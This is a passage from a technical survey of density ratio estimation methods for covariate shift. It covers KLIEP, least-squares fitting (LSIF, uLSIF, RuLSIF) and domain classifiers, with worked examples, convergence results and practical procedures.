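The algorithm reaches the same answer gradually. From w_A = w_B = 1 with τ = 0.01, the gradient step raises both weights to 1.5, and the projection lowers them to 0.91 and 1.35. A second pass gives 0.86 and 1.57. At the solution, the gradient is 50/0.625 = 80 for group A and 50/2.5 = 20 for group B. The gradients are in the same ratio as 0.8 and 0.2, so the projection exactly undoes the gradient step and the weights stop changing.

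The maximum of J here is 0.22, which is the KL divergence from the deployment distribution to the training distribution. In general, the maximum of J estimates this divergence, so KLIEP also measures how far the inputs have shifted.

### The log-linear version

Every gradient step in the original algorithm uses every deployment input, which is slow when there are millions of them. Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues (2009), in *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation*, removed this cost by modelling the logarithm of the ratio as a linear function of features ψ(x), which can be Gaussian kernels or the inputs themselves:

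ŵ(x) = exp(αᵀψ(x)) / [(1/n_tr) Σ_i exp(αᵀψ(x_i))].

The exponential is always positive, and dividing by its sample average makes the training weights average exactly 1. Both constraints disappear, and the coefficients can have either sign. The objective becomes

J = αᵀψ̄ − log[(1/n_tr) Σ_i exp(αᵀψ(x_i))],

where ψ̄ is the average of ψ(x′_j) over the deployment inputs. It is still concave, and its gradient is

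ψ̄ − (1/n_tr) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) ψ(x_i).

The gradient depends on the deployment sample only through ψ̄, which takes a single pass to compute. With 100 features, 1,000 training inputs and a million deployment inputs, each gradient after that pass uses about 100,000 feature values instead of 100 million.

Tsuboi and colleagues assume that computing J still requires all the deployment inputs, so they propose variants that avoid computing it by minimising the squared length of the gradient. In their timings, the variants took nearly constant time as the number of deployment inputs grew to a million, while the plain version slowed down. But by the formula above, ψ̄ is also enough to compute J, so the slowdown probably comes from the implementation, not the method.

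Setting the gradient to zero makes the weighted training average of every feature equal its deployment average. This is a form of mean matching, and Tsuboi and colleagues show that one of their variants, without its penalty, has the same objective as KMM. Unlike KMM, this variant returns a function.

This model can represent the Gaussian pair's ratio exactly, because exp(x − 1/2) is log-linear with the single feature ψ(x) = x and the coefficient α = 1. A finite sum of Gaussian kernels cannot match the ratio everywhere, because the sum falls to zero in both tails while the ratio keeps growing as x increases.

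Matching can also be impossible. If the average deployment input is larger than every training input, no weighting of the training sample can match that average. J then increases without limit as α grows, and nearly all the weight moves to the largest training input. In text, if a word occurs in the deployment documents but in no training document, its coefficient also grows without limit, although this doesn't affect the training weights. Tsuboi and colleagues keep the coefficients finite by subtracting a penalty proportional to ‖α‖² from J. They used this penalized method to adapt a Japanese word-segmentation model from everyday conversation to medical text, with 13,000 labelled sentences and about 300,000 features. Weighting raised the model's F score, which combines precision and recall, from 92.3 to 94.5.

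### A constraint or a subtracted term

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, arrived at nearly the same estimator while trying to estimate the KL divergence itself. They start from the identity

KL(p_te, p_tr) = max over g > 0 of { E_te[log g(x)] − E_tr[g(x)] + 1 },

where the maximum occurs at g = w. Replacing the expectations with sample averages gives an objective that subtracts the average training weight instead of fixing it at 1.

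Without a penalty, the two approaches give the same answer for any model that contains all positive multiples of its members, as KLIEP's kernel model does. Multiplying g by a constant c changes the objective by log c − (c − 1)ḡ, where ḡ is the average of g over the training inputs. This change is largest when c = 1/ḡ, so at the maximum the weights already average 1. This is why the multiplier in the two-group example was 1.

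The practical version that Nguyen and colleagues recommend subtracts a penalty (λ/2)‖g‖², where λ now sets the penalty's strength and ‖g‖ measures the complexity of g. By the same scaling argument, the training weights then average 1 − λ‖g‖², slightly less than 1. If g belongs to an RKHS, the solution has positive coefficients on kernels at the deployment inputs and the same negative coefficient on every kernel at the training inputs. The logarithm keeps g positive at the deployment inputs, but g can be negative at the training inputs, where users need the weights, so they should check for negative values.

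Nguyen and colleagues also tried placing log g in an RKHS, which guarantees positive weights and closely resembles log-linear KLIEP. Their convergence theorem doesn't cover this version, because the exponential can make g very large even when log g has a moderate norm. Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, connects log-linear KLIEP with a different identity, the Donsker-Varadhan representation:

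KL(p_te, p_tr) = max over f of { E_te[f(x)] − log E_tr[exp f(x)] }.

For any f = log g, this expression is at least as close to the true divergence as the one above, because log t ≤ t − 1. The two expressions are equal when g averages 1.

### How fast the estimate converges

Sugiyama and colleagues measure the error of the estimated ratio by the Hellinger distance,

h(ŵ, w) = √( E_tr[(√ŵ(x) − √w(x))²] ).

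The square roots make this distance less sensitive to errors in large weights. An estimate of 22 where the true weight is 12 is off by 10, but the square roots differ by only 1.2. Still, if both functions average 1 over the training distribution, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)| is at most 2h, so a small Hellinger distance implies a small average error. In Feng and Tian's bound, this average limits how much errors in the weights can add to the deployment loss.

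The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The true ratio lies between two positive constants, η₀ ≤ w(x) ≤ η₁, wherever the two populations have inputs.
- The kernels have a common upper limit, and the average of each one over the training distribution is at least some positive constant.
- The model is not too rich. Consider all the functions in the model that never exceed M. The logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every one of them to within δ grows no faster than (M/δ)^γ, for some γ between 0 and 2.

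With n inputs in each sample, the Hellinger distance then shrinks as n^(−1/(2+γ)), apart from a term for how well the model can approximate the true ratio. If the samples differ in size, the smaller one determines the rate. Halving the distance takes about four times as much data when γ is close to 0, eight times when γ = 1 and nearly 16 times when γ is close to 2.

The value of γ depends on how smooth the functions are. Nguyen and colleagues prove the same rate for their own estimators. They consider functions of d variables with s derivatives, for which γ = d/s, and no estimator can have a faster worst-case rate for this class. The theorem requires γ < 2, so the ratio must have more than d/2 derivatives, or more than ten with 20 input variables.

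Gaussian kernels can give a much faster rate when the true ratio is a mixture of the kernels in the model. Sugiyama and colleagues work through such a case with one input between 0 and 1. There γ can be as small as one likes, so the rate is almost n^(−1/2). This assumes that the user has a kernel width for which such a mixture exists.

If the set of basis functions is fixed and finite, and some further conditions hold, the coefficients converge at the rate n^(−1/2) to those of the function in the model with the smallest KL divergence, whether or not the model contains the true ratio. In the two-group example, the weight in group B has a standard error of about 0.56 with 100 inputs in each sample and 0.056 with 10,000. If the model doesn't contain the true ratio, some error remains however large the samples are.

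If all the limiting coefficients are positive, the estimation errors are approximately normal in large samples, so one could in principle calculate standard errors. If some are zero, the constraint α_l ≥ 0 cuts off part of the normal distribution. KLIEP's solutions tend to have many zero coefficients, so the usual normal standard errors will often be wrong. The theorem also treats the basis functions as fixed in advance, but in practice users take the centres from the deployment sample and choose the kernel width from the data.

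The bounds on the ratio are the most restrictive assumption. The Gaussian pair violates both, because exp(x − 1/2) grows without limit to the right and approaches zero to the left. It also violates the condition that every kernel's average over the training distribution exceeds some fixed positive constant. With σ = 0.5, a kernel centred at 0 has an average of 0.45, so the constraint limits its coefficient to about 2.2. For a kernel centred at 4, the average is 0.0007 and the limit is about 1,300. Kernels are centred at deployment inputs, which can lie arbitrarily far to the right, so no positive constant is below all these averages.

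Restricting both populations to inputs between −3 and 3 would keep the ratio between about 0.03 and 12. The theorem would then apply, though its unspecified constants depend on these limits. The theorem's lower bound on the ratio also excludes a common situation in which weighting causes no difficulty. If a hospital's training data include children but the deployment population does not, the correct weight for every child is zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. KLIEP can still work in such cases, though these theorems don't guarantee it. In simulations on the Gaussian pair, it was more accurate than dividing two density estimates.

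## Least-squares fitting: LSIF, uLSIF and the relative ratio

KLIEP needs an iterative algorithm because its objective contains a logarithm. Kanamori and colleagues use squared error instead, which makes the objective quadratic in the coefficients. Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) requires non-negative coefficients, and its unconstrained version (uLSIF) drops that requirement.

### Squared error without the true ratio

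Both methods look for the estimate ŵ with the smallest average squared error over the training distribution:

½ E_tr[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²] = ½ E_tr[ŵ(x)²] − E_tr[ŵ(x) w(x)] + ½ E_tr[w(x)²].

The unknown ratio appears in the last two terms. The last term doesn't depend on ŵ, so it cannot affect the choice. By the reweighting identity, the training average of ŵ(x)w(x) in the middle term equals the deployment average of ŵ(x). This leaves

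J = ½ E_tr[ŵ(x)²] − E_te[ŵ(x)].

The first expectation is estimated from the training sample and the second from the deployment sample. The first term penalises large values of ŵ at the training inputs, and the second rewards them where deployment inputs are common.

The error is an average over training inputs because those are the inputs users need to weight. Its square root is at least as large as the average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)|, so a small squared error also keeps down Feng and Tian's bound on the extra deployment loss. But squaring makes the fit sensitive to the largest weights. An error of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1, even if the true weight is so large that 10 is a modest relative error.

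J reaches its minimum, −½ E_tr[w(x)²], when ŵ equals w. This minimum indicates how much weighting will reduce precision, since the effective sample size is approximately n_tr / E_tr[w(x)²]. In the two-group example, E_tr[w(x)²] is 1.56, which gives the effective sample size of 64 mentioned earlier.

The model is again a weighted sum of non-negative functions,

ŵ(x) = Σ_l β_l ψ_l(x),

usually Gaussian kernels centred on up to 100 randomly chosen deployment inputs, as in KLIEP. (The coefficients are β_l here because α has another meaning below.) Define a matrix H and a vector h by

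H_lk = (1/n_tr) Σ_i ψ_l(x_i) ψ_k(x_i) and h_l = (1/n_te) Σ_j ψ_l(x′_j).

The sample version of J is then

½ βᵀHβ − hᵀβ.

H depends only on the training inputs and h only on the deployment inputs. With 100 kernels, the fit needs just a 100 × 100 matrix and a list of 100 numbers, however large the samples are.

Unlike KLIEP's, this objective does not constrain the weights to average 1. They average exactly 1 if the model contains the constant functions and there is no penalty. With Gaussian kernels and a penalty, users have to check the average.

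### LSIF and its regularisation path

LSIF solves

minimise ½ βᵀHβ − hᵀβ + λ Σ_l β_l subject to β_l ≥ 0 for every l.

Because no coefficient can be negative, penalizing their sum is the same as penalizing the sum of their absolute values (an L1 penalty). This sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and λ controls how many.

The coefficients are piecewise linear functions of λ. They are all zero when λ is at least as large as the largest entry of h. As λ falls, each coefficient changes linearly until a positive coefficient reaches zero or a zero coefficient becomes positive, at which point the slopes change. An algorithm can therefore move from one change point to the next, solving linear equations at each, to obtain the solutions for all λ, called the regularisation path, without a quadratic-programming solver.

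The path is useful for choosing λ, but computing it is numerically unstable. With a very small or very large kernel width, H is nearly singular, meaning some combinations of coefficients barely affect the weights at the training inputs. Rounding errors then shift the calculated change points, and the algorithm may set the wrong coefficients to zero. Each step starts from the previous one, so the errors accumulate as λ approaches zero. Adding a small number to the diagonal of H makes the equations easier to solve but introduces errors of its own, which also accumulate.

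Kanamori and colleagues demonstrated the instability with 50 training inputs, 100 deployment inputs and 30 kernels. At a kernel width of 0.3 the coefficients grew to about 14, and at 0.1 to more than ten million. They therefore recommend uLSIF for practical use.

### uLSIF: one system of linear equations

Without the constraint β_l ≥ 0, the L1 penalty's linear form would stop working, because it would reward negative coefficients. uLSIF replaces it with a quadratic penalty:

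minimise ½ βᵀHβ − hᵀβ + (λ/2) βᵀβ.

Setting the gradient to zero gives

(H + λI) β = h,

where I is the identity matrix. The user solves these equations and sets any negative coefficients to zero. The functions ψ_l are non-negative, so no weight can then be negative. Adding λ to the diagonal also keeps the equations well behaved unless λ is very small. The closed form even makes it possible to calculate leave-one-out cross-validation scores without refitting, which the discussion of tuning covers.

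Setting negative coefficients to zero after an unconstrained fit can give a different solution from solving the constrained problem. Suppose two kernels overlap heavily, so that H has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.45 elsewhere, and h is (0.5, 0.4). With λ = 0, the unconstrained coefficients are 1.47 and −0.53. Clipping gives 1.47 and 0, but the constrained solution is 1 and 0. The first coefficient was large only because it offset the negative one, which clipping removes. With λ = 0.05, the unconstrained coefficients are 0.95 and −0.05, so clipping leaves the first at 0.95, close to its constrained value of 0.91.

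Kanamori and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between the uLSIF and LSIF weights. The bound falls as λ or the kernel width increases. In their simulations, the actual difference was also small when λ and the kernel width were both large, and the two methods gave similar estimates overall.

uLSIF is still in use. *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024) applies it through the R package densityratio to compare synthetic data with the real data it imitates, citing its speed and its performance in earlier studies.

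### The two-group example

With one function for each group, as in the KLIEP example, the coefficients are the weights themselves. H has the training shares, 0.8 and 0.2, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and h contains the deployment shares, 0.5 and 0.5. uLSIF gives

β_A = 0.5 / (0.8 + λ) and β_B = 0.5 / (0.2 + λ),

while LSIF gives (0.5 − λ)/0.8 and (0.5 − λ)/0.2 as long as λ is below 0.5.

| Method | Weight in A | Weight in B | Average training weight | Weighted error rate | Error rate after dividing by the sum of the weights |
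|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, λ = 0 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| LSIF, λ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% | 25% |
| uLSIF, λ = 0.1 | 0.556 | 1.667 | 0.778 | 17.8% | 22.9% |

Without a penalty, both methods recover the true ratios. With a penalty, the weights average less than 1, and using them directly gives an estimated error rate far below the true 25%. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes most of the error for uLSIF. Some remains because the quadratic penalty lowers the weight in group A by 11% but the weight in group B by a third. Groups that are rare in training have small diagonal entries in H, so the penalty shrinks their weights most, and these are usually the weights that matter most for the correction.

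Rescaling fully corrects the LSIF weights here, but only because the two groups make up equal shares of the deployment sample. The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every entry of h, so if group B had made up 10% of the deployment sample, λ = 0.1 would have reduced its weight to zero.

The penalty can also make uLSIF leave out part of the deployment population that lies far from the training sample. In the earlier case, 10% of the deployment inputs form a distant cluster, and KLIEP gives the nearest of 100 training inputs a weight of about 10. Suppose a single kernel equals 1 throughout the cluster, 0.01 at that training input and 0 at all the others. Its entry in h is 0.1, and its diagonal entry in H is 0.01²/100 = 0.000001. If we ignore the other kernels, the training input gets a weight of 1,000 with λ = 0 but only 0.01 with λ = 0.1. The penalty thus removes the cluster's contribution,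 which lowers the average weight by about 0.1. An average well below 1 can therefore come from shrinkage, missing coverage or both, and rescaling the weights hides the difference between these causes.

### How the error depends on the sample sizes

For fixed basis functions and a fixed λ, Kanamori and colleagues derive how the expected value of J depends on the size of the training sample:

E[J(β̂)] = J(β*) + c/n_tr + smaller terms.

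Here β̂ is the fitted solution, β* is the solution unlimited data would give with the same penalty, and c is a constant that depends on the distributions, the basis functions and λ. For uLSIF, the result assumes that no unlimited-data coefficient is exactly zero before clipping, and that n_te grows faster than n_tr², so that sampling error in h becomes negligible. LSIF has a similar expansion under the same condition on the sample sizes.

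Few applications would meet this condition comfortably, since n_tr² is a million with only 1,000 training inputs. Kanamori and colleagues' own simulations used 1,000 deployment inputs and 50 to 200 training inputs.

The condition may be stricter than necessary. In the two-group example with λ = 0 and 100 training inputs, c/n_tr is about 0.025, almost all of it from group B. Sampling error in h adds about 0.008 with 100 deployment inputs and 0.0008 with 1,000. The amount added with 1,000 inputs is only about 3% of c/n_tr, even though 1,000 is far below n_tr² = 10,000.

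J(β*) includes the error from the choice of kernels and the penalty. This error stays the same however large the samples are, so the expansion doesn't imply that ŵ approaches the true ratio.

### The kernel version

Convergence to the true ratio requires a richer model. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2012), in *Statistical analysis of kernel-based least-squares density-ratio estimation*, search the whole RKHS for ŵ and replace the penalty on the coefficients with (λ/2)‖ŵ‖². They call the method kernel uLSIF, or KuLSIF. Its solution satisfies, at every input x,

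λ ŵ(x) = (1/n_te) Σ_j K(x, x′_j) − (1/n_tr) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) K(x, x_i).

The right side is the difference between the two smoothed counts that KMM is designed to make equal. The weights at the training inputs approach the unconstrained KMM solution as λ shrinks to zero, as in Que and Belkin's regularised KMM.

To find ŵ, one solves n_tr linear equations for the weights at the training inputs, with the same K and κ as in KMM:

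(K + n_tr λ I) w = κ.

With the two-group kernel and λ = 0.1, these equations give 0.556 and 1.667 again. Solving them directly takes on the order of n_tr³ operations. For large samples, Kanamori and colleagues found that minimising the quadratic objective numerically was faster, with computing time that grew roughly as n_tr² in their experiments. The estimate can be negative, but replacing negative values with zero never increases its error, because the true ratio is non-negative.

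In the convergence theorem, as in the one for KLIEP, a number γ between 0 and 2 measures the complexity of the model. If w belongs to the RKHS and λ shrinks at a suitable rate, the root mean squared error over the training distribution shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/(2+γ)), where n is the size of the smaller sample. With a Gaussian kernel on a closed and bounded set of inputs, γ can be arbitrarily small, so the rate is close to n^(−1/2).

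Unlike the theorem for KLIEP, this one allows the ratio to be zero, as it is for the children in the hospital example. However, every function in the RKHS of a bounded kernel is bounded, so assuming that w belongs to the space rules out the Gaussian pair. With a Gaussian kernel on an interval, the assumption also rules out w(x) = 1, the case of no shift, because zero is the only constant function in that space. Adding a constant to the kernel allows w(x) = 1.

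The numerical advantage of least-squares fitting over other methods does not depend on the true ratio. The squared loss has the same curvature at every weight. The curvature of KLIEP's logarithm is 1/ŵ(x)², so it is 16 times as large at a weight of 0.625 as at a weight of 2.5, and such differences can raise the condition number. Kanamori and colleagues prove that KuLSIF has the smallest worst-case condition number, over all possible density ratios, in a broad class of estimators that includes Nguyen and colleagues' version of maximum likelihood.

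### The relative density ratio

An unbounded ratio is difficult for all the methods so far. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, estimate a different function, which is always bounded. For a number α between 0 and 1, the relative density ratio is

r(x) = p_te(x) / [α p_te(x) + (1 − α) p_tr(x)] = w(x) / [α w(x) + 1 − α].

The denominator is the density of a mixture that draws a share α of its inputs from deployment and the rest from training. This density is at least α p_te(x), so r(x) cannot exceed 1/α. The relative ratio equals w(x) when α = 0 and approaches 1 everywhere as α approaches 1. For the Gaussian pair with α = 0.5, r(x) rises from 0 to 2 along an S-shaped curve.

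Yamada and colleagues fit r by least squares and call the method RuLSIF. The derivation is the same as before, except that the average of the squared estimate is now over the mixture:

H_lk = (α/n_te) Σ_j ψ_l(x′_j) ψ_k(x′_j) + ((1 − α)/n_tr) Σ_i ψ_l(x_i) ψ_k(x_i).

RuLSIF uses the same vector h as uLSIF. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) points out that only H differs, so RuLSIF keeps the closed-form solution and numerical stability.

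In the two-group example with α = 0.5, the mixture is 65% group A and 35% group B. The relative ratios are 0.5/0.65 = 0.769 for group A and 0.5/0.35 = 1.429 for group B, much closer together than the ordinary ratios of 0.625 and 2.5.

Yamada and colleagues analyse a measure of how different two distributions are, the average of (r(x) − 1)² over the mixture. The leading term of their error bound contains the largest value of r as a factor, and that value falls as α rises. In simulations with 300 inputs from each distribution, RuLSIF's estimates of r also tended to improve as α rose from 0 to 0.5 and 0.95. But each value of α defines a different r, which becomes flatter and easier to estimate as α rises. With α = 0.95, the two groups have relative ratios of 0.971 and 1.031. Estimates of these ratios can be very accurate, but using them as weights would correct almost none of the shift.

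The relative ratio also stays finite where the two populations don't overlap. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) uses α = 0.5 for this reason when training neural networks to compare generated data with real data. In a region that only one of the two samples reaches, the ordinary ratio can be infinite, but the relative ratio with α = 0.5 is either 0 or 2. That value is informative when comparing distributions, but it cannot make up for missing training inputs under covariate shift.

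### What weighting by the relative ratio loses

The reweighting identity holds for r only if the labelled examples come from the mixture. They come from p_tr instead, so weighting them by r(x) shifts the sample only part of the way towards deployment.

With weights of 0.769 and 1.429, the weighted training sample is 68% group A and 32% group B, whereas the deployment population is evenly split. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives an estimated error rate of 19.5%. This is between the unweighted 16% and the true 25%, and more data would not bring it closer to 25%. In exchange, the effective sample size is 92 instead of 64. Using r can therefore be a reasonable compromise for fitting a model when the true weights are very uneven, but it gives a biased estimate of deployment performance.

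One can also recover the ordinary ratio from the relative one:

w(x) = (1 − α) r(x) / (1 − α r(x)).

This turns 0.769 and 1.429 back into 0.625 and 2.5. But the formula magnifies errors when r is close to 1/α. With α = 0.5, a small error in r causes an error in w about ½(w + 1)² times as large. The factor is 1.3 in group A, 6.1 in group B and 87 in the Gaussian pair at x = 3. At that point the true relative ratio is 1.85 and the true weight is 12.2, but an estimate of 1.90 gives a weight of 19. An estimate of 2 gives an infinite weight, and anything above 2 gives a negative weight.

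### An estimator for unbounded ratios

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, control this problem by limiting the relative ratio before converting it. Earlier methods for unbounded ratios, they report, truncated w itself or modelled its logarithm. Their estimator has three steps:

1. **Relative ratio.** Choose α and estimate r in an RKHS from equally many unlabelled training and deployment inputs. The weighted mean of the mixture should match the deployment mean, subject to regularisation. With the most common form of regularisation, this is KuLSIF with the mixture in place of the training distribution.
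2. **Truncation.** Set negative values to zero and lower any value above D/(αD + 1 − α) to that limit, where D is the largest weight allowed.
3. **Inversion.** Convert the result to w with the formula above. Every weight is now between 0 and D.

With α = 0.5 and D = 20, the limit on the relative ratio is 1.905. If the first step gives an impossible value of 2.1 at some input, the second step lowers it to 1.905 and the third converts that to a weight of 20.

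The theory makes two main assumptions, for inputs from a closed and bounded set. The first is that the training average of w(x)^m is finite for some m greater than 2. This allows the ratio to be infinite at some points, as long as very large values are rare enough. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the deployment density is −log x. The ratio is then also −log x, which goes to infinity as x approaches 0, but the average is finite for every m.

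The second assumption is that r belongs to the RKHS and has a smoothness index s of at least ½. This can fail even when the first assumption holds. In the same example, r is bounded, but its slope becomes infinite as x approaches 0. Every function in a Gaussian RKHS has a finite slope there, so the assumption fails for a Gaussian kernel.

With n inputs in each unlabelled sample, the root mean squared error of the estimated relative ratio shrinks as n^(−s/(2s+1)). No estimator can have a faster worst-case rate under this assumption. The theorem for w lets D grow with n, because a fixed D would leave the largest weights permanently too small. But inversion can magnify errors by a factor of order D², so the error in w has a slower guaranteed rate:

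n^(−(s/(2s+1)) × (1 − 4/m)).

If every m is allowed, the exponent for w can come arbitrarily close to the one for r. With s = 1 and m = 8, halving the error takes 8 times as much data for r and 64 times as much for w. If m is 4 or less, the bound for w doesn't shrink with more data, even though the assumptions allow any m above 2. One example is uniform training inputs with a deployment density of ¾x^(−1/4), where the average of w(x)^m is finite only for m below 4.

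The theorem sets D = n^(2s/(m(2s+1))), which shows how D should grow but is not a practical rule. With s = 1, m = 8 and a million inputs in each sample, it gives D = 3.2, and that limit would remove most of the largest weights in many problems. Users also don't know s or m. The guarantees require a minimum sample size, which is more than 80,000 for s = 1, a kernel with K(x, x) ≤ 1 and 95% confidence.

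Liu and colleagues also analyse a kernel regression fitted with these weights. If the true regression function belongs to the RKHS and every m is allowed, the regression can converge almost as fast as if w were known. Ignoring constants, this requires at least n_lab^(1 + 1/(2s)) unlabelled inputs of each kind, where n_lab is the number of labelled examples. For 1,000 labelled examples, that is about 32,000 when s = 1 and a million when s = ½. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how the estimator compares with uLSIF or with a simple cap on the weights at ordinary sample sizes. Liu and colleagues warn that regularisation, truncation and inversion each add bias, and leave correcting it to future work.

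## Domain classifiers: turning a classifier's odds into weights

A domain classifier estimates the probability that an input came from the deployment sample rather than the training sample. The odds implied by that probability give the density ratio. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can do this, so the method needs no special software. However, the probabilities have to be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than sorting most inputs into the right sample.

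### From odds to weights

Pool the two samples and label each input 1 if it came from deployment and 0 if it came from training. Let q(x) be the probability that a pooled input with value x has label 1. By Bayes' rule,

q(x) = n_te p_te(x) / [n_te p_te(x) + n_tr p_tr(x)].

The probability of label 0 has the same denominator, with n_tr p_tr(x) on top. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves odds of (n_te/n_tr) w(x), so

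w(x) = (n_tr/n_te) × q(x) / (1 − q(x)).

In the two-group example, the pool contains 50 deployment inputs and 20 training inputs from group B. The odds are 50 to 20, and the samples are the same size, so the weight is 2.5. In group A the odds are 50 to 80, so the weight is 0.625. With 500 deployment inputs instead of 100, the odds in group A become 250 to 80, or 3.125. Multiplying these odds by n_tr/n_te, which is now 0.2, gives the same weight as before, 0.625.

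The factor has to match the class proportions that the classifier learned from. Many software packages can reweight or resample the classes so that they count equally, in which case the odds equal w(x) and the factor should be 1. Someone who balances the classes in the example with 500 deployment inputs and still multiplies by 0.2 gets a weight of 0.125 for group A instead of 0.625.

The probability q(x) also equals α r(x), where r(x) is the relative density ratio and α is the share of deployment inputs in the pool. A domain classifier therefore estimates a bounded function. The difficulty comes from converting q(x) to odds, just as it comes from converting the relative ratio back to the ordinary density ratio.

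The formula is correct only if the second sample represents the whole deployment population, which is not always the case. For example, a bank may want a model for all loan applicants but have outcomes only for those it accepted, who were 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B. A classifier that separates rejected from accepted applicants gives odds of rejection of 0.25 in A and 4 in B. Using these odds as weights makes the accepted applicants resemble the rejected ones. To represent all applicants, the weights should instead be proportional to 1 divided by the probability of acceptance, which gives 1.25 in A and 5 in B. Dividing these values by 2, their average over the accepted applicants, gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5.

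### Where the method came from

Medical statisticians used similar reasoning long before the machine-learning literature on covariate shift. In a case-control study, researchers recruit fixed numbers of people with and without a disease, so the proportion of cases in the sample does not measure how common the disease is. Prentice and Pyke (1979) showed how to estimate relative risk from such data with a model that distinguishes cases from controls. *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation* (Menon and Ong, 2016) also cites Qin (1998) and Cheng and Chu (2004), who used the link between classification and density ratios to estimate densities when the form of their ratio is known.

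Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer applied the idea to covariate shift in *Discriminative Learning for Differing Training and Test Distributions* (2007). In a longer paper, *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (2009), they tested it on spam filtering, text classification and landmine detection.

Bickel and colleagues objected to fitting the weights first and the predictor afterwards. The best parameters for the two models depend on each other, so optimising them in sequence generally misses the joint optimum. They minimise a single objective instead:

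Σ_i (n_tr/n_te) exp(vᵀx_i) ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)) + D(v) + penalties.

The sum runs over the labelled training examples, f is the predictor, v contains the coefficients of a logistic domain classifier, and D(v) is that classifier's total log loss on the pooled inputs. The factor in front of ℓ is the weight. The 2007 version, which used the logistic loss for the predictor, was not convex. In 2009 Bickel and colleagues showed that a suitable loss, such as an exponential one, can make the problem convex.

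Joint training can distort the estimated density ratio. The weights multiply the predictor's losses in the objective, so shrinking the weights of badly predicted examples lowers the total. In the two-group example, suppose the predictor is fixed, with an average loss of 0.1 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Without penalties, the joint objective is smallest at weights of 0.54 and 1.30, while the true ratios are 0.625 and 2.5. Larger samples don't help, because both parts of the objective grow in proportion. Bickel and colleagues also describe a two-stage approximation, which is safer for estimating w(x). It fits the domain classifier on its own, then uses the resulting fixed weights to train almost any type of predictor.

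### The procedure

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the two-stage method with held-out predictions. Adding a normalisation step gives the following procedure:

1. Pool the inputs and label each one by the sample it came from.
2. Split both samples into folds, for example five. For each fold, fit the classifier on the other four.
3. Use that classifier to predict q(x) for the training inputs in the fold it has not seen.
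4. Convert each probability to odds and multiply by n_tr/n_te, counting only the inputs that the fold's classifier learned from.
5. Divide all the weights by their average.

The folds protect against overfitting. A fully grown decision tree can memorise the pool and give every training input a probability of zero, and hence a weight of zero. Less flexible models also give probabilities that are too low for the training inputs they were fitted to, but the error is smaller.

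Dividing only the training sample into folds changes the factor in step 4. With 100 training inputs in five folds and all 500 deployment inputs in every fit, each classifier learns from 80 training inputs, so the factor is 80/500 = 0.16. Using 100/500 = 0.2 would make every weight 25% too large.

Normalising in step 5 cancels any constant error of this kind, so the class-size correction could be skipped if the factor is the same in every fold. The correction is still worth making because, with it, an average weight far from 1 before normalisation is a warning sign. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026) also normalise classifier odds to average 1 in a particle physics method, described in *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*. They point out that normalisation does not repair local errors in the classifier.

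With plenty of data, a separate sample can replace the folds. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, do this at Meta, where they use the current ad-ranking system's logs to predict how well new systems would perform. The deployment inputs are the ads that a new system would choose. In their simulations, they use 20,000 logged examples for the domain classifier and another 20,000 for the model that predicts clicks. They compare several new systems at once, so they train one classifier to tell all the systems apart, with equal class sizes. Dividing the classifier's probability for a new system by its probability for the current one then estimates the density ratio between those two.

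If there are several training samples, each needs its own density ratio relative to the deployment population. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* fits a separate classifier for each of its two labelled samples, because they may differ from the deployment population in different ways.

### Calibration instead of accuracy

Accuracy depends only on whether q(x) is above or below one half, but the weights depend on its exact value. In the two-group example with equal samples, the most accurate rule assigns group A to training and group B to deployment, which is right for 130 of the 200 pooled inputs, or 65%. The correct probabilities, 0.38 for A and 0.71 for B, achieve this accuracy, but so do 0.49 and 0.51, which give weights of 0.96 and 1.04. So do 0.01 and 0.99, which give weights of 0.01 and 99.

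High classifier accuracy is not desirable in itself. If there is no shift, the correct probability is 0.5 everywhere and no classifier can beat chance, yet the correct weights all equal 1 and are easy to use. Accuracy close to 100% means that the populations barely overlap, so weighting will probably fail.

The accuracy of the weights depends on the classifier's calibration. In a calibrated classifier, for example, 90% of the inputs given a probability of 0.9 come from deployment. Small departures from calibration matter most at high probabilities, because the derivative of the odds with respect to the probability q is 1/(1 − q)². The following table shows the effect of a probability that is too low by 0.01 when the sample sizes are equal.

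| True probability | True weight | Derivative of the odds | Weight if the probability is 0.01 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 400 | 15.7 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 10,000 | 49 |

If a classifier outputs a probability of 0.90 where 0.95 is correct, the weight is 9 instead of 19. Log loss, the usual training objective, increases only slightly, from 0.199 to 0.215 on average at the affected inputs, and these may be only a small part of the pool. Two classifiers with almost the same log loss can therefore produce very different large weights. *KMM-CP* cites this sensitivity to calibration, and the high variance of the weights when the populations overlap little, as reasons to use kernel mean matching instead.

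### When the odds converge to the density ratio

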